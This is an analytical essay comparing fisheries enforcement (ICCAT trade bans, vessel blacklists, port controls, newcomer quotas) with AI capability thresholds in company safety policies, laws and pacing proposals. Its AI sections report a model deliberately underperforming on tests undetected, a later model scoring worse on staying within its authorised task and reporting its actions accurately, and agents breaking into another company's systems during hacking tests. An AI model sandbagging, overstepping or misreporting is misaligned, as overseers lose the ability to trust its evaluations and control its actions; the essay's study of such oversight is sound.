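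Each regional fisheries body has had to find its own way to handle Taiwan's participation. Taiwan is a member of WCPFC under the name Chinese Taipei and a cooperating non-member of ICCAT. It has no seat on the Indian Ocean tuna commission, which is an FAO body, although Taiwanese vessels fish in the Indian Ocean.

ICCAT has used the link between benefits and compliance against Taiwan at least once. In 2005 it concluded that Taiwanese vessels had been passing off Atlantic bigeye as fish from other oceans, and cut Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 by more than two thirds, to 4,600 tonnes. Taiwan then scrapped many of its longliners. ICCAT could impose this penalty because Taiwan had a quota, which a complete outsider would not have.

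### Import bans

Members can refuse a non-member's fish without its consent. ICCAT (1994) adopted a plan for bluefin under which members would first ask non-members to cooperate, then review their response each year, and finally restrict imports from those that still did not cooperate.

ICCAT used data on catches, trade and vessel sightings to identify Belize, Honduras and Panama in 1995. A year later Belize had not replied and Honduras had replied but not acted, so ICCAT (1996) told members to ban bluefin imports from both. Trade documents showed that Panama was still exporting significant amounts of bluefin to Japan, but ICCAT (1996) gave it more time, with a ban to start on 1 January 1998 unless Panama could prove by then that it had changed.

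ICCAT (1999) extended the bans against Belize and Honduras to swordfish after neither country had taken substantive action. In 2000 it banned bigeye from five countries. Campaigners in Scoop's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Wins Major Battle Against Pirate Fishing* (2000) counted some 280 longliners under those countries' flags.

| Year of decision | Fish | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bluefin | Belize, Honduras, Panama |
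| 1999 | Swordfish | Belize, Honduras |
| 2000 | Bigeye | Belize, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, St Vincent and the Grenadines |

The bans changed governments' behavior. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and ICCAT lifted its ban the next year. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005, and their bans ended too. Belize ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement in 2005 and Panama joined it in 2008, though Honduras still has not. Other pressures may have contributed, but all three had ignored or put off ICCAT's requests until they faced a loss of trade.

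The effect on the ships is less clear. Each time ICCAT banned one country's fish, some of the fleet seems to have moved to another country's registry. An owner can change flags in weeks, while ICCAT took more than two years after identifying Panama to ban its fish. Three of the five countries in the 2000 decision had not been on the earlier lists. At its 2002 and 2003 meetings, ICCAT lifted some bans and imposed new ones on Sierra Leone, Georgia and landlocked Bolivia. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Rule to Implement Trade Restrictive Measures* (2004) put these changes into American law.

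A country-wide ban also punishes honest vessels under the same flag, and it exposes members to a trade-law complaint if they tolerate the same conduct among themselves. Under a later ICCAT measure, trade restrictions are a "last resort" and must be fair, non-discriminatory and consistent with World Trade Organization rules. That standard is hard to meet for a body whose own members caught about twice their bluefin limit in 2007.

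### Following the ship and the fish

Blacklists target individual vessels rather than the states whose flags they fly. Members of a regional fisheries body list ships that have broken or undermined its rules, then refuse them licenses, port services and new registration. A list works best if it identifies each ship by the permanent number that the International Maritime Organization assigns to its hull, because owners can quickly change a ship's name.

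The toothfish poacher *Thunder* kept fishing for years after CCAMLR blacklisted it in 2006. It used a series of names and flags and earned its owners tens of millions of dollars. The blacklist made the ship harder to supply and easier to identify, but it took a private pursuit to stop it. In 2015 ships from the campaign group Sea Shepherd followed the *Thunder* for 110 days, until it sank off São Tomé. Nigeria removed it from its ship register during the chase.

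A vessel's owner is harder to trace than the vessel itself. At a conference in Mombasa in 2026, a group of states including Panama, Peru and South Korea backed a charter under which industrial vessels would carry unique identifiers and governments would collect the names of their real owners. IANS, citing a magazine published by the US military, reported that China declined to sign.

Another approach is to track the fish through catch documents. Under CCAMLR's toothfish scheme, which began in 2000, the flag state must validate a shipment's papers, and participating countries refuse imports without them. CCAMLR estimated that illegal and unregulated vessels took about 33,000 tonnes of toothfish from its area in 1996/97 and under 3,000 in 2003/04. Most of that drop came before the scheme started, so the documents explain only part of it. Naval patrols and the depletion of the best grounds also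 discouraged poachers, and some moved outside CCAMLR's area. Papers can also be false, and a flag state that sells registrations to poachers may validate whatever they submit.

### Port controls

Every fishing vessel has to land its catch somewhere, or transfer it to a ship that will. Article 23 of the Fish Stocks Agreement gives port states "the right and the duty" to support conservation rules. They may inspect ships that enter voluntarily and prohibit landings of fish caught in ways that undermine those rules. FAO's 2009 Port State Measures Agreement adds a common procedure, under which a foreign vessel must ask permission and describe its catch before it arrives. The port can refuse entry or send inspectors to check its gear, fish and records.

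These controls apply to any foreign ship that calls at a participating port, even if its flag state has not signed any agreement. They extended to more ports in 2025, when China, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine joined the port treaty (World Fishing, 2025). China has agreed to inspect foreign vessels in its ports, but it has not ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, which would let other countries board Chinese vessels.

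The port treaty does not require states to apply the same checks to their own fleets, so a Chinese vessel returning to a Chinese port is subject to China's domestic controls instead. Owners can also avoid checks by transferring fish at sea or using lax ports, and a single lax port can make its neighbors' checks less effective. Still, a long detour uses up fuel and fishing time, so port controls are more useful than a boarding right that depends on finding a ship in the open ocean.

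### What newcomers are owed

The agreement directs outsiders to join, but the members may have already divided the catch. When members decide on a newcomer's share, Article 11 requires them to consider factors including the state of the stock, the existing level of fishing, each state's fishing practices, its contribution to conservation and research, and the needs of coastal communities and developing states. The article doesn't rank these factors, and it doesn't guarantee newcomers a quota or a hearing.

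Established members can cite the first few of the Agreement's criteria for deciding new members' fishing rights, since a stock already fished to the limit leaves no catch to allocate and a newcomer has had little chance to contribute research. A developing coastal state can cite the last ones. NAFO warned in a 1999 resolution that its stocks were fully allocated and that new members could expect little beyond new fisheries and a small quota set aside for "others". A state with idle ships would gain little by joining on those terms, and might do better to fish outside the rules and later cite its catches as a record of fishing there.

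Suppose ten members share a catch of 100 thousand tonnes equally and an outsider takes another 12 thousand. To keep the total at 100 thousand, each member has to give up 1.2 thousand tonnes. If import bans halve the price of the outsider's fish, its 12 thousand tonnes earn only as much as 6 thousand sold legally, so a quota slightly above 6 thousand should persuade it to join. Each member would then give up a little over 0.6 thousand tonnes, about half of what it gives up if the outsider stays out. Without the bans, the outsider would want at least 12 thousand tonnes and the members would save nothing. Deterrence therefore reduces the quota members must give up to admit an outsider, while members that admit nobody have to rely on deterrence alone.

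A generous allocation to one newcomer may encourage others to follow. Five newcomers with 6 thousand tonnes each would take 30 percent of the catch. Late entry can also discourage members from rebuilding a stock, a problem Munro and colleagues discussed. If ten members cut their combined annual catch from 100 to 40 thousand tonnes for four years, each gives up 24 thousand tonnes. An eleventh state that joins afterward with an equal share gets about 9 thousand tonnes a year without having given up anything. Members could ask it to accept half a share for the first five years, so that it gives up nearly as much as each of them did, or to buy quota from a member that isn't using it.

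Newcomers are easiest to admit when the total quota is rising. In 2023, the countries newly given a share of the South Pacific jack mackerel quota included Belize and Panama, two of the countries ICCAT had sanctioned in the 1990s. Most existing members gave up part of their percentage shares, but because the total grew, they could still catch about 10 percent more fish than the year before.

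## Capability thresholds that AI developers and governments have set in advance

No treaty like the Fish Stocks Agreement covers AI, so companies have written most of the thresholds themselves. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a developer or government has said in advance will trigger specified safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might promise that once a model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such requests.

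Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later counted 12 company policies, eight of which had conditions for halting development.

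### How developers test for a threshold

Developers can't safely find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon by letting people try to build one, so they use substitute tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests, such as questions on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower studies, including trials by outside experts. A model that refuses dangerous requests would score badly even if it were able to answer them, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses. It also gives that version the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to improve its performance.

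Tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

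A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe, though it doesn't mean Astra would underperform unprompted.

### Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds:

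- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- It can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on it heavily enough, and give it enough access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
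- It can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI itself.

Anthropic has defined the last threshold most precisely. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, measured as the equivalent growth in training scale, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 for progress to count as doubled.

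In July Anthropic clarified that this test depends on the overall pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old speed. The threshold would not be crossed, even though AI was doing as much as human researchers to drive progress. Anthropic uses the overall pace because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't indicate.

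Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy fixed more in advance. The 2023 version specified tests and called for a sixfold safety margin before a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and dropped the margin because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to set one. It also changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below.

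The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations by itself. Its two main reasons were that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped while others continued, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the highest security standard proposed by RAND, a research institute, would probably need help from national security agencies.

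Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated research threshold. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, can't show that it is safe, and has a careless rival three months behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but the policy leaves that choice open when competitive pressure would be strongest.

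In return, the 2026 policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether this justification is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some directors, must also approve.

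*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are fair. Anthropic's old promise to stop regardless of its rivals was never tested, and breaking it in a crisis might have done more damage than withdrawing it early. But Anthropic's decision to disclose more doesn't require other companies to do the same.

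### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance |
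| AI self-improvement | Is worth a skilled mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security during development and, for the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical threshold, the framework says to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

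OpenAI's 2025 revision made self-improvement a separate area and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. It also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI thought did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than an unconditional right to object, but they could still permit a large drop in protection. If a rival's filters stopped 50 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 90 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to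 60 percent and still be more protective, so only its own estimate of the overall risk would prevent the drop.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. These levels have covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

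Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal body to approve a written safety case before the company releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The company also acknowledges in the framework that its security measures will bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels and a stronger security standard but found the governance section thin and the outside accountability limited.

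### What the law requires

Governments have started to require AI developers to adopt policies with capability thresholds, but they mostly let the companies set those thresholds. The laws do specify how much computing a developer can use in training before the requirements apply.

| Law | Computing threshold (operations) | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
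| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's |

Companies can show that they comply with the EU law by signing and following its voluntary code of practice. The code names four risks to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each company then defines its own risk levels, mainly by what its models can do, and decides which are acceptable. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the underlying law.

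SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow their published framework. That penalty is small for a company of that size. The law makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but a company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of the three laws specifies a capability at which a developer must stop.

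Companies may keep separate documents for legal purposes. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). According to that document, it depends on the legal computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not. The promise to halt is in the Preparedness Framework rather than the document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

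### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI has also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

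Because the waiting period would apply to every developer under the law, it would address the problem that led Anthropic to loosen its own policy. But regulators would need to define "much stronger", and computing power is becoming a poor measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they may fall below the threshold in California's law. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, which would be below the EU threshold too.

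Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. The criticism has some merit, since a large company can afford tests and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But the wait would mainly restrict companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and lawmakers could exempt small developers from much of the rest of the plan.

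### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, a package of filters and security controls designed mainly for the weapons threshold. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

Anthropic had set this response in advance. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company narrowed those safeguards by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model (Anthropic 2026). It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from the few employees capable of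 theft. That may be right, but revising a standard days before having to meet it invites doubt about the reason. Anthropic later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so the episode shows little about what it would do if a threshold required a long delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

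None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned hacking, and none does now, so the policy did not specify when to restrict a model like Mythos Preview or when to lift the restriction. Anthropic could have released the model widely without crossing any of its thresholds.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold became the first test of a promise to halt development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level.

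| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

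The pause also came about because AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's hacking tests. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some training to secure its research systems.

The evidence on Astra was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in a browser component. Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and these trials covered only a few, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously.

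Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is less clear. It continued some work on Astra throughout August under stricter controls. The promise applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company can argue that it specified them at once. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published 11 days after the first warning, still described a revision as future work. OpenAI had set the threshold and promised to halt in advance, but it wrote most of the standard for ending the halt after that standard was needed.

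That standard also lacks a number. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is as open to interpretation as the fisheries treaty's "very low". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor refused 59 percent. This is a large improvement, but nobody outside the company can tell whether 85 percent would have met the standard.

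Later in September, OpenAI canceled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

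OpenAI had set only part of this response in advance. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the company's framework requires safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI also had internal standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended. But the framework gives no failing score for alignment tests and doesn't say that OpenAI will withhold a model that fails them. If OpenAI had released the model with the same scores, outsiders could not have pointed to a published rule that it had broken. Because OpenAI gave up a release expected within weeks, its decision is better evidence of restraint than safeguards that delay nothing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

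### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its judgments more than its policy requires. The policy requires a full external review only when a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust must approve its choice.

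Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even with the extra material that Anthropic had shown METR. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October 2026 METR published a review of a later claim by Anthropic that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reassurance based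 on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

The October review also shows that a reviewer's conclusions can depend on access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic gave METR examples that it left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

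## Applying the fisheries procedure to an AI capability threshold

The first step for states under the Fish Stocks Agreement is to name a danger level in advance, and AI developers already do this. Over three decades, fisheries bodies have learned what else must be in place before a danger level restrains anyone. Most of these lessons apply to AI, but AI differs from fishing in ways that affect how strict a trigger should be.

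Researchers looking for models for AI thresholds have mostly turned to fields other than fisheries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. *Governing the unprecedented*, an essay on lessons from climate policy, argues that climate and AI experts talk to each other too seldom. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) covers the aims of such agreements and how states leave them, and cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Paris Agreement on climate.

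The closest environmental comparison is probably Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*. It adapts the idea of planetary boundaries, thresholds past which environmental damage can become irreversible, to look for the points at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The group's announcement, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), covers nine areas, including mental health, democracy and financial markets. The group adds that using too little AI also has downsides, so its safe range has both a lower and an upper limit. But these boundaries apply to how a whole society uses AI, and a developer can't test a single model against them. Fisheries limits are better suited to testing a single model because they tie one measured quantity to one agreed response.

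### A danger limit and a working target

Suppose the leading developers agree on a test of how much a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the developers set the danger limit at 60.

Fisheries bodies keep such a limit separate from their target, because a fleet that aims at the limit will cross it about half the time. The idea of a target applies only in part to AI. Managers want a fish stock to stay near its target, but nobody wants a model to have a particular amount of weapons ability, and developers want general ability to keep rising. A more useful target would be a deadline for the safeguards. Developers could aim to finish and test all the safeguards they need at 60 while their best model still scores in the 30s.

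The limit also needs a fixed baseline. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most company frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, not with what people could do without AI. Each increase can then look acceptable because the last one did. Fisheries scientists have made a similar mistake by basing a limit on the lowest recorded biomass of a stock that fleets had already depleted. The same paper criticizes thresholds that don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, so the invented test specifies a novice.

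### A margin that grows with uncertainty

The developers can copy the ICES buffer, which widens as estimates become less certain. Their test has a typical error of 6 points, and they repeat it every three months.

| Reason for the allowance | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 1.645 × 6 | 10 |
| Ability the test fails to draw out | Estimated from trials with better tools | 5 |
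| Growth before the next test | 2 points a month × 3 months | 6 |
| Total | | 21 |

Action therefore starts at a score of 60 − 21 = 39, so a model that scores 42 triggers it. The model's real ability is probably about 47, and it will grow to about 53 by the next test. With an error of 6 points, there is a 12 percent chance that it will then be above 60. For a model that scores 39, the chance is 5 percent, which is the risk ICES accepts for fish.

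Each allowance has some basis in real measurements. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a general capability score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The range extends further above the score than below it, so a symmetrical margin could leave too little room for the model being more capable than its score. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the effort testers put into the tools and prompts that bring out a model's ability.

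Growth is the hardest allowance to set. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. If growth on the invented test doubled to 4 points a month, the trigger would have to fall to 33.

More frequent or more accurate testing raises the score at which action starts. If the developers tested every month, the growth allowance would be only 2 points and action would start at 43, so the model scoring 42 would pass. If they kept testing quarterly but halved the measurement error, action would start at 44. Fishing states that pay for surveys can similarly use a smaller safety margin.

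The calculation optimistically treats the 5 and the 6 as known. If each has a typical error of 3 points, the combined error is about 7.3 points (the square root of 36 + 9 + 9), and the trigger falls to 37.

### A written response that starts early

Northern cod showed the harm in having a target without an agreed response. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Control Rules* (2016) argues that agreeing on actions beforehand makes management more efficient and avoids difficult political negotiations. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules* describes a state law that requires a recovery plan once a fishery crosses its limit. A comprehensive rule there specifies the right action at every stock level.

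Where many fisheries rules use a slope, the AI developers could use steps:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 39 | Test every three months |
| 39–49 | Test monthly, start expert trials within 30 days, build the safeguards for 60, and do not publish the model |
| 50–59 | Start no larger training run, and give access only to approved users |
| 60 or more | Stop training until an outside panel confirms that the safeguards meet a standard written beforehand |

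Developers already test AI models in stages. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes a quick comparison with earlier models, followed by tests of skills that would remove a "bottleneck" for an attacker, such as laboratory technique. In the most demanding tests, novices attempt a simulated version of the attacker's task with and without the model. Under a graded response, developers would attach a consequence to each stage.

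The last row matters because a halt needs written conditions for ending as well as for starting. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, it had not yet written most of its standard for resuming. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed something closer to a complete rule. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests judging progress by how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Researchers call the error in these predictions pretraining loss, or perplexity when they express it another way, and a lower value means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they had met a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

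The proposal to limit pre-training perplexity includes a condition for going past the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that the proposal does not say who should judge whether developers have met that condition. Larsen, Lifland and Westover want a reasonable third party to decide. The Fish Stocks Agreement has a similar gap, which regional bodies have filled in different ways.

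### Provisional values by analogy

Under Annex II, states that can't calculate a limit for a stock should borrow one from a better-known stock. *Evaluating the sustainability of a de facto harvest strategy* (2023) did this for spot prawns in British Columbia, which had no formally adopted limit. It used 30 percent of the biomass that produces maximum sustainable yield as the limit, a default from the northwest Atlantic. California allows expert judgment where data are extremely poor, but asks managers to pair it with monitoring.

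If the AI developers had no studies of chemical weapons, they could use the trigger for biological weapons, lowered by a fifth from 39 to 31, until they had run their own trials. That would be safer than having no trigger until they had a well-founded number.

Borrowing works only if the two measurements are comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is easier to predict, so a raw comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared perplexity limit than they are. People at OpenAI replied that developers could easily adjust for this.

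AI tests also stop being useful much sooner than fish surveys. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores can't rise much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting them. If developers set a limit of 60 on one test and kept using it until models stopped improving, they would learn nothing from the later scores. They should define the limit by the real task, then recalculate the corresponding score whenever they replace the test.

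### Simulated trials

The Pacific bluefin simulations revealed a vulnerability to long runs of poor spawning while members could still address it. AI developers can't simulate as much because they have no accepted model of how capabilities grow, but they can check whether their trigger would work under different assumptions.

If a model's real ability grows by 2 points a month, it could be at 54 on the last quarterly test before it reaches 60. The test understates ability by 5 points on average, so the average score would be 49. There is about a 5 percent chance that the score falls below the trigger of 39. If growth has doubled to 4 points a month without anyone noticing, real ability at that last test is only 48, the average score is 43, and the chance of missing the trigger rises to 25 percent. Earlier tests might reach the trigger, but not if they all share the same fault.

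A fisheries simulation suggests how to choose a trigger when nobody knows which assumption is right. *Risk‑calibrated harvest control rules for applied fisheries under productivity shifts* (Ianelli, 2026) simulates a pollock-like stock under two assumptions about how well it breeds at low numbers, and looks for a single fishing rate that keeps the combined risk of ending below 20 percent of unfished biomass at 5 percent. Similarly, if the AI developers think growth rates of 2 and 4 points a month are equally likely, a trigger of 35 gives an average 5 percent chance of a miss across the two rates.

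Developers can also test a threshold against past models. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises people might have written in 2020, such as to pause if a model deceived its developers or broke out of containment in a toy example, and argues that developers should act as if they had made them. A fair back-test would also count how many harmless models the rule would have stopped. After adopting the rule, developers should keep checking it against new results. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2019) treats this kind of feedback loop as one of the main reasons harvest strategies work.

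### A narrow override clause

For an AI test, the exceptional circumstances that justify an override might include leaked answers, a technical fault or clear evidence that the model recognized the test. The 2025 ICCAT dispute is a reason to decide whether the evidence is exceptional before anyone works out what accepting it would allow. ICCAT's members also turned a 120 percent tolerance into a quota, and AI developers could do the same with any tolerance in their rule.

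Suppose they allowed a 20 percent tolerance on the limit of 60, so that nothing below 72 counted as a breach. With the same 21-point margin, action would start at 51 instead of 39, and the model scoring 42 would no longer trigger it. Only 9 points would separate the trigger from the real danger limit of 60. The allowances for hidden ability and growth account for 11 points of the margin, so the 12-point tolerance would use up the entire 10-point allowance for measurement error and 2 of those 11 points. A model scoring just under 51 would have a 63 percent chance of being above 60 by the next test.

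A safer clause might read: "If an outside panel finds within 30 days that a test was invalid, the developer will repeat it. Until the developer has a valid result, it will follow the stricter of the responses that the old and new evidence support." The developer would then gain nothing by prolonging a dispute over the test.

### Opt-outs and outsiders

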